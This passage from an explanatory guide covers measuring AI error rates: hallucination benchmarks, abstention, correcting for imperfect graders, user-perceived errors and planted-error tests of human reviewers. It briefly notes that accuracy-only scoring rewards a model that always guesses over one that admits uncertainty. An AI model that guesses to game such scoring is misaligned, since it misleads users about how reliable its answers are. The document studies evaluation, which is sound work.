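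Browsing greatly lowers the error rate. OpenAI reports a rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five fields, including law, tax and news. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), citing Mashable, gives an average of 10.9% that falls when the model can browse, though the 10.9% may be a share of responses rather than claims.

OpenAI's hallucination results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not continue this series. In August 2026, OpenAI tested two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and the smaller Luna, on three sets of prompts: production conversations heavy in factual content, conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access again looked for errors. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions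 and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI states that the underlying rates do not reflect how common errors are in production. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports factual errors only on user-flagged conversations, with the same warning.

The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which Astra scores 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The benchmark appears to measure false claims about the model's own capabilities, so the 4.2% is not an update of the 4.5% from August 2025. The 2026 results are good evidence that the newer models make fewer factual errors on difficult prompts, but they don't measure how often an ordinary ChatGPT answer is wrong.

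### When the system declines to answer

When a system says it doesn't know, it leaves the question unanswered without stating anything false. An evaluator can therefore divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions or by the number the system answered. The table below gives both rates for OpenAI's SimpleQA results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
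| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

The nano model gets a smaller share of all questions wrong than gpt-5-thinking, but a far larger share of the questions it answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the mini model with o4-mini and reports that the error rate across all questions fell from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for the mini model, while accuracy barely changed. As a share of answers given, errors fell from 76% to 54%. Users of the mini model therefore get far fewer wrong answers, but still have reason to distrust the answers they get.

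If unanswered questions never reach the reviewers, e in the formulas for residual error is the error rate per answer given. The evaluator should also report the share of questions left unanswered, since somebody may have to answer them by hand.

The share of right answers cannot replace either rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that scoring by this share alone treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike, so a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. It can also leave the error rate almost unknown. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of tests on Anthropic's models, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% of a set of hard questions correctly. From that figure alone, its error rate per question could be anything up to 59%. Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. If all its other answers were wrong, it erred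 on 27% of questions, or 31% of answers given.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Expert labels are expensive, so developers often use another model as the grader. The share of outputs that it flags, p, follows the same formula as the share that reviewers flag. The grader's catch rate is called its sensitivity, Se, and the share of correct outputs that it passes is its specificity, Sp. Solving for e gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

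e = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 12% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The formula gives an error rate of 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 outputs, about 93 are wrong and the grader flags 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 correct ones, for a total of 120.

The corrected error rate depends on the estimates of Se and Sp, and small errors in specificity can change it a lot. If the evaluator estimated specificity from 200 correct outputs and the grader passed 190 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 91% to 97%. With sensitivity held at 80%, the corrected error rate could then be anywhere from about 4% to 12%. If the grader flags a smaller share of outputs than its estimated false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative error rate, which means that either the specificity estimate is off or errors are too rare for this grader to measure.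 OpenAI found a very low rate of fabricated facts in its replayed ChatGPT conversations but noted that its judge has lower precision for that category, so a larger share of its flags are false alarms.

The formula also fails without any such warning if Se and Sp were measured on outputs unlike those under test. A grader that catches blatant errors from an old model may miss subtle ones from a new model. It may also share blind spots with the system it grades. In the open-ended benchmark tests of August 2025, OpenAI used o3 both as the grader and as one of the models tested. If o3 tends to accept its own mistakes, the tests understated its error rate and therefore the newer model's advantage over it.

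Scoring both models with the same grader does not cancel out these problems. With the grader above, a true fall from 10% to 5% would appear as a fall from 12.5% to 8.75%, a reduction of 30% instead of 50%. With a grader that raises no false alarms but catches 80% of the old model's errors and only 40% of the new one's, the same change would appear as a fall from 8% to 2%, a reduction of 75%. The reductions of roughly 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be too high or too low.

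OpenAI checked its August 2025 traffic grader by having people judge the same claims, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. The grader flagged at most 12.9% of any model's claims, so in a random sample of those claims its flags could account for only about half of the 25% disagreement. Either the people rejected many claims that the grader had accepted, or the validation sample contained far more flagged claims than ordinary traffic. Because the agreement rate alone doesn't give the grader's sensitivity or specificity, the 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims that it flagged is compatible with quite different true error rates. The true rate is 3.2% if the grader's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 98%, but 9% if the grader raises no false alarms and misses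 half of all errors.

### Combining machine and expert labels

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines the grader's labels on every output with expert labels on a random subsample, so it doesn't need sensitivity and specificity values from elsewhere. The experts label the subsample without seeing the grader's verdicts. The evaluator starts with the share of all outputs that the grader flagged, then adds the error rate the experts found in the subsample minus the share the grader flagged there.

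Suppose the grader flags 12% of 10,000 outputs, and experts find 40 errors (10%) in a random subsample of 400. The grader had flagged 32 of those errors and 20 correct outputs, which together make up 13% of the subsample. The correction is 10% minus 13%, or −3 points, and adding it to the grader's 12% gives an estimate of 9%. This is lower than the 10% from the expert labels alone because the grader flagged a larger share of the subsample than of the full set.

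The 95% interval is about ±2.7 points, compared with ±2.9 from the expert labels alone, so the 10,000 machine labels narrow it very little here. The grader disagrees with the experts on 28 of the 400 outputs, almost as many as there are errors. If it disagreed on only eight, with four misses and four false alarms, the interval would shrink to about ±1.5 points. Matching that with experts alone would take about 1,500 labels. A bad enough grader makes the interval wider than it would be with the expert labels alone, though tuned versions of the method reduce this problem by giving a poor grader less weight.

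If an organisation can get a few hundred expert labels on the outputs it cares about, this method is usually safer than the Rogan–Gladen correction. It still depends on the experts being right, and the estimate applies only to the version of the system that produced the outputs. The subsample also has to be random. Although most of the errors are among the flagged outputs, experts who check only those can correct for false alarms but won't find the errors that weren't flagged. In the example, 32 of 52 flagged outputs were real errors, so checking only flagged outputs would give an estimate of about 7.4% instead of 9%.

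Even a random subsample may contain none of the errors the grader missed if those misses are rare. If the grader misses an error in one output out of 200, a subsample of 400 will contain two such outputs on average, but about 13% of the time it will contain none. When it contains none, the estimate doesn't correct for missed errors, and the usual formula gives an interval that is too narrow.

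## Measuring the error rate users perceive

A company that reports a "user-perceived" error rate may have measured users' estimates in a survey, their flags and complaints, their ratings of particular outputs, or their edits and rejections. These measures can give very different rates even for the same people using the same system.

Imagine that an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain an error. Users recognise 50 of the faulty drafts and suspect 30 correct ones, so they believe 80 drafts are wrong. They report four of the 80 with a feedback button. They change 600 drafts, mostly to adjust the tone or add a detail. A month later, someone asks them how often the system makes mistakes, and the average answer is 15%.

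| Measure | What it records | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey estimate | How often users remember the system being wrong | 15% |
| Flags and complaints | Suspected errors that users bothered to report | 0.4% |
| Ratings of a random sample | Users' verdicts on drafts that the evaluator picked | about 8% |
| Edits and rejections | Drafts that users changed or discarded, for any reason | 60% |

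The raw error rate here is 10% and the perceived rate is 8%. Only the ratings estimate the perceived rate directly.

### Why users' beliefs differ from the truth

The perceived rate is below the raw rate here because the users' 50 misses outnumber their 30 false alarms.

Some false alarms come from users who are mistaken about the facts, perhaps because their knowledge is out of date. Others come from differences in style, as when a doctor calls a note wrong because she would have phrased it differently. Memorable failures also raise survey estimates of the error rate, since a lawyer who once found an invented case in a draft may remember it better than 200 accurate citations.

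Users underestimate the error rate when they read an output and miss the error, or when they never check the output at all. Even experts can miss errors, and a later section covers physicians who judged AI drafts safe but missed errors that researchers had planted. Failing to check outputs can make the perceived rate almost meaningless. If users paste 90% of a system's answers into their work without checking them, their beliefs about those answers are mostly guesses based on the other 10%.

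Even if the error rate users perceive equals the rate in the reference labels, users may be wrong about which outputs contain errors. They could suspect 100 of 1,000 drafts while a different 100 are faulty. An evaluator should compare users' verdicts with the reference labels draft by draft. Suppose users suspect 80 of 1,000 drafts, 100 drafts are wrong, and 50 are in both groups. The comparison would show that users recognise 50% of wrong drafts and wrongly suspect 3.3% of correct ones, which is more useful than knowing that the perceived rate of 8% is close to the actual rate of 10%.

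### Survey estimates

Surveys are cheap and can reach people whose usage nobody logs, but many measure trust instead of errors. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in its 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers that 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. Two-thirds complained of solutions that were almost right. Stack Overflow doesn't develop the leading models, but it recruited respondents largely through its own channels, so they may not represent all programmers.

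The 46% is a share of people, not the share of outputs they thought were wrong. A programmer can reasonably distrust a tool that is wrong 2% of the time if she can't tell which 2%, while someone else may trust a tool that is wrong 20% of the time because its mistakes crash the program immediately.

A user survey should ask a specific question, such as "Of the last 20 summaries you used, how many contained a factual error?" This wording specifies the unit of count, the period and roughly what counts as an error. The surveyor should also ask how many of the 20 the respondent checked. The survey should include people who have stopped using the system, because if the users with the worst experiences have left, surveying only current users will make the system look better than it was.

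Averaging over people gives a different result from averaging over outputs. Suppose nine people each use a system for 10 outputs and estimate that 20% are wrong, while a tenth person uses it for 910 outputs and estimates 2%. The average estimate is 18.2% across people, but 3.6% when weighted by outputs. Either may be worth reporting, but only the weighted figure can be compared with a raw error rate per output.

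Respondents may also repeat a number they have read. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the hallucination rate listed on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra dropped from 4.2% to 2% within three hours and was back at 4.2% the next day. A reader could easily mistake this figure for the share of answers that are wrong, although the benchmark is much narrower. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report didn't give the number of test items. A surveyor can separate experience from hearsay by asking respondents to describe the last error they found themselves.

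### Flags and complaints

A flag is a user's report that something in an output seemed wrong. For each flag, a developer needs to save the output, the flagged passage, the user's reason and the system version. The developer also needs to record how many outputs users saw, because the flag rate can't be calculated without that number.

The expected number of correct flags is the number of outputs × the raw error rate × the chance that a user notices an error × the chance that a user who notices it reports it. Users also flag some outputs that are correct, which adds to the total. If a company moves its feedback button to a better place and users report one suspicion in 10 instead of one in 20, flags double although the system hasn't changed. Flags usually understate the perceived rate because most people don't report the mistakes they notice. They can overstate it if many people report the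 same output, or if the developer counts complaints about tone and slow replies as errors.

Flags are still good for finding errors. If someone has explained what is wrong with an answer, a developer can check the explanation and see whether the next model makes the same mistake.

OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged for factual errors. It removes identifying details, has newer models respond, and reports how often their responses contain any factual error and how often they repeat the error the user flagged. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on such conversations and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. (The roughly 60% reduction in the previous section was relative to a different model, GPT-5.5 Instant.) In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially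 fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were especially large at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI later added similar results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, compared with their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

The two results can differ because a conversation is in the set only if an earlier model made a specific mistake. Another attempt may avoid that mistake by luck or replace it with a different one. Suppose a model answers 900 easy requests, each with a 5% chance of error, and 100 hard ones, each with a 55% chance. It makes about 100 errors, 45 on easy requests and 55 on hard ones. If users flag all 100 and the developer reruns the same model on those requests, it will get about 32 or 33 wrong. The error rate on the flagged set falls from 100% to about 33% even though the model hasn't improved. To measure a new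 model's improvement, the developer therefore has to rerun the old model too.

The 33% is also far above the model's overall error rate of 10%. The gap would be different if errors were spread more evenly across requests, or if users flagged only some kinds of error. To get the overall rate from the flagged set, OpenAI would already need to know how common errors are in all conversations, including unflagged ones, which would make the flagged set unnecessary.

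The test can measure progress on the kind of conversation in which users notice errors. Counting any error in the new response covers slightly more, since the grader may find mistakes that no user would have noticed. But the test still misses conversations in which every error was subtle. A new model could fix every error in the flagged set while making more mistakes on obscure tax questions, where few users can spot them.

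The size of the improvement also depends on the prompts. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on flagged conversations, but 52.5% fewer on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. Neither figure measures how much the error rate fell in ordinary use.

Users may also flag statements that are correct. If nobody checks these flags, a new model will look better when it stops making those statements. An expert should confirm each flagged error before it enters the test set.

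### Ratings of particular outputs

An evaluator can measure the perceived error rate per output by picking outputs at random and asking the people who used them whether anything was wrong. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, that came close to this. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to create 7,545 clinic notes. The project team asked each physician to rate 10 drafts on each of two days. Despite regular reminders, most rated fewer than 20, and the group rated 356 in total, or 4.7% of the notes.

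The physicians reported whether each draft contained any of four kinds of error and rated its potential for harm from 0 to 5, assuming nobody corrected it.

| Kind of error | Share of rated notes | Share rated 4 or 5 for harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination (something nobody said) | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Accidental inclusion (something said but wrongly included or attributed) | 9.3% | 1.4% |
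| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

32% of the notes had at least one error that the physician rated 1 or higher, and 5.3% had at least one rated 4 or 5. The serious errors included a wrong dose in a treatment plan and an instruction to start aspirin that the physician hadn't given.

These are perceived errors, so the true rate may be higher or lower. The question about omissions asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included when writing the note alone, so some reported omissions may reflect differences of habit rather than real gaps. But the physicians may also have missed errors, because they compared the drafts with their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later, not with a recording. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, which is practical for busy clinicians but leaves little time for a line-by-line check. The 32% is close to the 31.3% in the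 audit of three AI scribes, but that audit used different notes, different scribes and a much more elaborate procedure, so the match doesn't show that the physicians identified the right errors.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their results could have been biased because the physicians had volunteered as early adopters and some rated more drafts than others. If early adopters are more forgiving, physicians as a whole would perceive a higher error rate.

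A future pilot could improve on this by having software select notes at random and show the form soon after each visit. The form should ask separately whether anything in the draft is false, whether anything necessary is missing, and whether the physician would simply have written it differently. The pilot should also follow up on notes that physicians don't rate, because a physician in a hurry may skip both the form and the review.

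### Edits and rejections

Edit logs can cover every draft without a questionnaire. The organisation saves the system's draft and the final version, and software counts the differences. The organisation should also log drafts that users discard or regenerate, since these have no final version to compare.

In the California pilot, the scribe's vendor counted every word that physicians added, deleted or replaced, and divided the total by the length of the final note. For technical reasons, only 960 of the 7,545 notes had individual figures. In these, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

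If every edited note counted as wrong, the perceived error rate would be 85%, but in the ratings it was 32%. The two sets of notes are different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that physicians edit many drafts they would not call wrong. The most striking case is the ear, nose and throat specialists, who changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 of their notes with edit data but gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated. Only three such specialists took part, so this may reflect personal habits. Across all physicians, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

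Counting words is also a poor way to measure how important a change is. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one clinician corrected "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to "500 mg", which replaced two words. Another added a sentence about what a pleasure it was to see the patient, which would count as a change several times larger.

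Guo and colleagues read the edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at another California medical centre, instead of just counting words. They divided the changes into 713 units of one or more sentences. Of these, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medications and 25.9% diagnoses, with some units in several categories. Only 11.6% involved terminology and 7.2% language and style, so most edits in this sample were more than cosmetic.

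Even an edit that changes a note's content may not correct an error. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" alters a symptom, but the draft may have been accurate, just less detailed. Conversely, the researchers classed a change from "due to" to "likely due to" as style, although it may correct a claim that was too strong. Agreement between the coders was moderate, at 0.57 after correction for chance. The sample also contained only edited notes, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all drafts needed editing. To estimate a perceived error rate from edit logs, evaluators should have people classify a random sample of drafts, including unedited ones, and count only the changes that fix something false or add something the review standard requires.

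A fall in edits can also mean either that the system has improved or that clinicians are missing more errors. Suppose 300 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and clinicians correct all 300 and edit no others. If a better system halves the number of faulty drafts, clinicians will edit 150. They will also edit 150 if the system stays the same but they are tired and correct only half of the faulty drafts. The number of edits is the same, but the medical record contains no faulty notes in the first case and 150 in the second.

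Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time to detect changes in physicians' vigilance. This is a sensible way to flag a possible problem, but someone still has to find the cause. If clinicians sign long notes within seconds of opening them, weak review becomes the more likely explanation. The most direct test is to have an expert check some of the unedited notes.

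### When users check only the suspicious outputs

Users rarely check outputs at random. They look more closely at the ones that seem odd, and the errors they find can lead an evaluator to overestimate or underestimate the error rate. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. It arises in medicine when doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients whose first test looked suspicious. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that also works for AI outputs.

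Suppose users receive 1,000 outputs, check the 200 that look suspicious, and find 40 wrong. Dividing 40 by 1,000 gives 4%, which fairly measures the errors users know about but would be the overall rate only if all 800 unchecked outputs were correct. Dividing 40 by 200 gives 20%, which would be the overall rate only if the suspicious outputs were typical. To estimate the raw error rate, experts check 100 of the other 800 at random and find five wrong. This suggests that 5% of the 800, or about 40, are wrong, which brings the total to about 80 errors in 1,000 outputs, or 8%.

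As with oversampled requests, we weight the error rate in each group by the group's share of all outputs:

error rate = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%

Simply pooling the checks would give 45 errors in 300 outputs, or 15%.

The extra sample also shows how well users' suspicion detects errors. We can use it to estimate that users found 40 out of 80 errors, or half. Without it, the only errors on record would be the ones users found, so they would appear to have found them all.

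The estimate is rough because each error in the experts' sample stands for eight among the unchecked outputs. The 95% interval for five errors in 100 is about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the overall error rate could be between about 5% and 13%. Checking 400 of the 800 unchecked outputs instead of 100 would more than halve the width of that interval. Checking more of the suspicious outputs would not help, since users have already checked all of them.

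The users' verdicts on the 200 outputs, which we have so far taken as correct, may be wrong. Suppose experts recheck these outputs too and find that four of the 40 that users rejected were fine, while eight of the 160 that users passed were wrong. The suspicious group then contains 44 errors, and the overall estimate rises to 8.4%. If rechecking all 200 is too expensive, experts can check random samples of the 40 and the 160 and weight the results in the same way.

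The correction assumes that, within each group, the outputs that experts check are no more likely to be wrong than the ones they don't. Random selection satisfies this assumption. If the experts check whichever of the 800 outputs someone later complains about, the bias returns. The Begg–Greenes method works without random selection if the choice of what to check depended only on things the evaluator recorded, such as document type or the system's stated confidence. This is unlikely when users choose what to check, because they often pick an output that looks wrong to them, and nobody has recorded that impression.

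## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

To calculate a catch rate, an evaluator has to know how many errors reviewers missed as well as how many they found. Experts can recheck the outputs, but this takes a lot of work when errors are rare. At a raw error rate of 1%, they would need to check about 5,000 outputs to find 50 errors. A planted-error test takes less work. The evaluator puts known errors into outputs, mixes these outputs with the reviewers' ordinary work, and counts how many of the planted errors the reviewers find. Software engineers have used this method, which they call error seeding, since the 1970s.

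### Setting up the test

The planted errors should resemble the system's real errors, in about the same proportions. The best source is the list of errors that experts confirmed while measuring the raw error rate. If 40% of those were omissions, about 20 of 50 planted errors should be omissions. The evaluator can also reuse the faulty outputs, provided the reviewers haven't seen them. If there are too few, the evaluator alters correct outputs, usually adding one error to each, and removes other signs of the edit. For example, if deleting an allergy from a clinical note leaves a heading empty, the evaluator should delete the heading too, unless the system also leaves empty headings.

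Someone other than the reviewers then has to confirm that each altered output is wrong under the review standard. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience reviewed 120 of its scores, covering ten aspects of each of 12 videos. The researchers had raised or lowered 34 of these scores by at least two points. They then excluded eight of the 34 under rules that removed cases where the experts had no clear consensus or where spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. With all 34 included, the experts might have been marked down for accepting scores that weren't clearly wrong.

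Planted errors should appear in reviewers' normal queue, in the usual format and with the usual deadlines. The overall error rate should also stay realistic, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, as the next section explains. Suppose a system makes errors in 4% of its outputs, or about 40 in 1,000. Adding 50 outputs with planted errors would raise the error rate to 90 in 1,050, or 8.6%. Adding the same 50 to 5,000 outputs would raise it only to about 5%.

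Experiments often plant far more errors than this. Dong and colleagues altered 28% of the scores, although only six of the 86 scores they left alone were off by more than one point. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. The review warns against applying the study's figures directly to practice. If a hospital's AI is wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, radiologists there may be less alert to its mistakes.

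Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when. Dong and colleagues told their experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that anyone had altered them. Such a warning is fair, but it may raise the catch rate above its level in routine work.

The queue also needs correct outputs, which give the false-rejection rate. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would look perfect. In the EduPanel study, experts rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and Dong and colleagues counted a 1 or 2 as flagging an error. The experts caught 44% of the 26 usable planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the 80 scores that were about right. By the formula for residual odds, discarding every flagged score would have multiplied the odds of error by 0.56/0.90, or 0.62, a reduction of only 38%. Counting a 3 as a flag too would raise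 both the catch rate and the false-rejection rate.

Finally, no planted error may reach a patient, client or user. It is safest to run the test on invented or closed cases, though reviewers may be less careful if they know nothing depends on the result. In live work, software can hold each altered output after the reviewer signs it and put the original back in the queue. The original still needs review because it may contain natural errors. A second person with a list of the planted errors should confirm that all 50 have been removed, including any copies in billing systems or search indexes. The test shouldn't use live work if even a short delay could hurt someone.

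### Noticing an error and correcting it

Reviewers may notice an error and fail to fix it, or remove one without noticing it. For each planted error, the evaluator should therefore record whether the reviewer pointed it out, whether the final version still contains it, and whether the reviewer released that version. Suppose reviewers release all 50 outputs with planted errors, with these results:

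| | Error gone from the final version | Error still there | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer noticed the error | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Reviewer did not notice it | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 50 |

The reviewers noticed 30 of the 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 60%. They fixed 25 of those 30, so repair success is 83%. They also accidentally removed three errors they hadn't noticed, perhaps while shortening the text. The other 22 outputs (44%) are released with the planted error. An evaluator who only compared drafts with final versions would see that 28 errors had disappeared but wouldn't know how many the reviewers had noticed.

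Evaluators should record whether an output was released separately from whether the reviewer caught its error, because reviewers can block an output for an unrelated reason. If a doctor discards a note because of its layout, the wrong dose in it does no harm, but the doctor hasn't caught the error. To tell these cases apart, evaluators can ask reviewers to mark the faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it.

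In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues measured what reviewers sent. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a drug name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

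At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis, and only one dealt with all four errors. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, so a survey alone would have made the tool look reliable. About 15% of the 18 messages in the simulation would have gone out with one of the four errors (two-thirds of four, divided by 18), but this figure depends on how many errors the researchers included.

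The researchers counted an error as missed if it was still in the message after the physician's edits. This would include a typo that the physician noticed but left in, thinking the patient would understand. The true catch rate could therefore be somewhat higher than a third.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 left each error in, so at least four must have edited other parts of the draft and still sent the error.

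The study included only four errors, so the average depends on those particular errors as much as on the physicians. Testing more physicians would give a better estimate of how often they miss these four, but would not show how often they miss others.

The EduPanel study measured more directly whether experts notice errors. The experts first scored each video without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its rationale, rated their agreement with it, and could revise their own score. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score contained a planted error, and 17% where it was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own ratings.

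This finding is weaker than it sounds, because an expert who has already scored a video fairly has no reason to revise that score after seeing a bad AI score. Revisions towards the planted error and away from the reference would be more worrying. These made up 17% of the revised ratings, or about 11 ratings out of the 312 in which an expert faced a planted error. The experts failed to flag more than half of the planted errors but rarely moved their scores towards them, perhaps because they had committed to their own scores first. The study doesn't measure how well experts correct errors, since nobody asked them to correct the AI's scores.

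Hudes's opinion piece *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians received written neurocritical-care cases with AI advice. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation, but about half of the targeted decisions were still safe. Physicians could reject a bad recommendation without suspecting manipulation, so the number who detected it does not measure how many errors they caught. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

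### What reviewers are told to look for

A catch rate also depends on the reviewers' instructions, which complicates a widely reported comparison between people and AI models. The comparison began with a 2008 study in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, in which researchers sent altered reports of three clinical trials to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, reports that each manuscript contained nine major and five minor errors and that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each one. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, or 29%.

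A 2026 medRxiv preprint from a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California repeated the test with 15 language models. GeekWeek, a Polish technology site, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors and that even the weakest found more than half. The preprint gives the human reviewers' rate as 27%, slightly lower than 2.6 out of nine (29%), perhaps because it counts errors differently. The models might have seen the old trial reports in training, so the researchers also planted errors in 58 trial reports published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access, and the best results reached 99%.

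The human reviewers, however, were not asked to list every flaw, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model will not stop looking. The models also benefited from current guidelines for running and reporting trials, and some of those guidelines were not yet in common use in 2008.

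Reviewers can miss most of the errors in a manuscript and still usually find at least one. If every reviewer had a 29% chance of finding each of the nine major errors independently, 95% of reviewers would find at least one. The true share was probably lower, because the number of errors found varied more between reviewers than this assumes. On one manuscript, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, compared with the 1.4 that chance alone would produce if all reviewers were equally good. Still, most reviewers could have found a good reason to reject the paper while missing most of its errors.

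The 27% is therefore a better measure of what an editor in 2008 could expect from an ordinary review than of what the reviewers could have found if asked to list every error. An author relying on the reviewers' comments to correct the paper would still have missed most of the errors. An evaluator should give reviewers the instructions they follow in normal work. If their job is to accept or reject whole documents, each test document should contain only one planted error, because a reviewer who finds one of several may stop before reaching the others.

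The models also reported flaws in 14% to 29% of the control cases, where the researchers had planted no errors. These reports are false alarms only if the original papers were sound. The flaw reported most often was that the results didn't adequately support the conclusions, and some of these reports may have been correct, even for papers in leading medical journals. Measuring false rejection properly requires checking the controls as carefully as the planted errors.

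### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

Once the test is over, the catch rate on planted errors can be used to estimate how many natural errors the reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 ordinary outputs along with 50 that contain planted errors, and catch 30 of the 50. This gives a catch rate of 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. They also flag 72 of the ordinary outputs, and experts confirm that 24 of these really are wrong. If the reviewers caught the same share of natural errors as of planted ones, then

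natural errors in total = natural errors found × planted errors / planted errors found = 24 × 50/30 = 40

The reviewers found 24 of an estimated 40 natural errors, a catch rate of 60%, so about 16 remain. If the true catch rate is 72%, there were about 33 natural errors and 9 remain. If it is 46%, there were about 52 and 28 remain.

The other rates follow if each faulty output contains one error. The raw error rate is 40/1,000, or 4%. The reviewers wrongly flagged 48 of the 960 correct outputs, so the false-rejection rate is 5%. If the organisation discards the 72 flagged outputs, it accepts 928, and the residual error rate is 16/928, or 1.7%, with a range of about 1.0% to 3.0%. The planted errors count only towards the catch rate. The method's main advantage is that the experts had to check only the 72 flagged outputs instead of all 1,000.

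The range of 9 to 28 is too narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty about the catch rate. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 60% would find more than 24 of 40 natural errors in some batches and fewer in others. Allowing for this variation widens the range to roughly 6 to 35 remaining errors. The range could be wider still if only a few reviewers handled all the planted errors, since one careless reviewer could then lower the catch rate a lot. Each reviewer should see several planted errors, and the evaluator should calculate the interval from the variation between reviewers as well as between errors.

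Planting more errors reduces only part of the uncertainty. If reviewers caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the interval for the catch rate would shrink to about 53% to 67%, and the first range would narrow from 9–28 to about 12–21. But the number of natural errors found would still vary by chance, and the evaluator can reduce that uncertainty only by reviewing more ordinary outputs.

The formula is misleading when reviewers find no natural errors, because it estimates that none exist. If a batch contained three errors, reviewers with a 60% catch rate would miss all of them about 6% of the time. An evaluator in this position should report that the batch could easily contain two or three errors, rather than reporting zero.

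### Comparing planted and natural errors

The estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. If they aren't, planting more errors would not correct it. For example, if reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, the 24 natural errors they found came from a total of 60, so 36 remain instead of 16. If they catch 80% of natural errors, only 6 remain.

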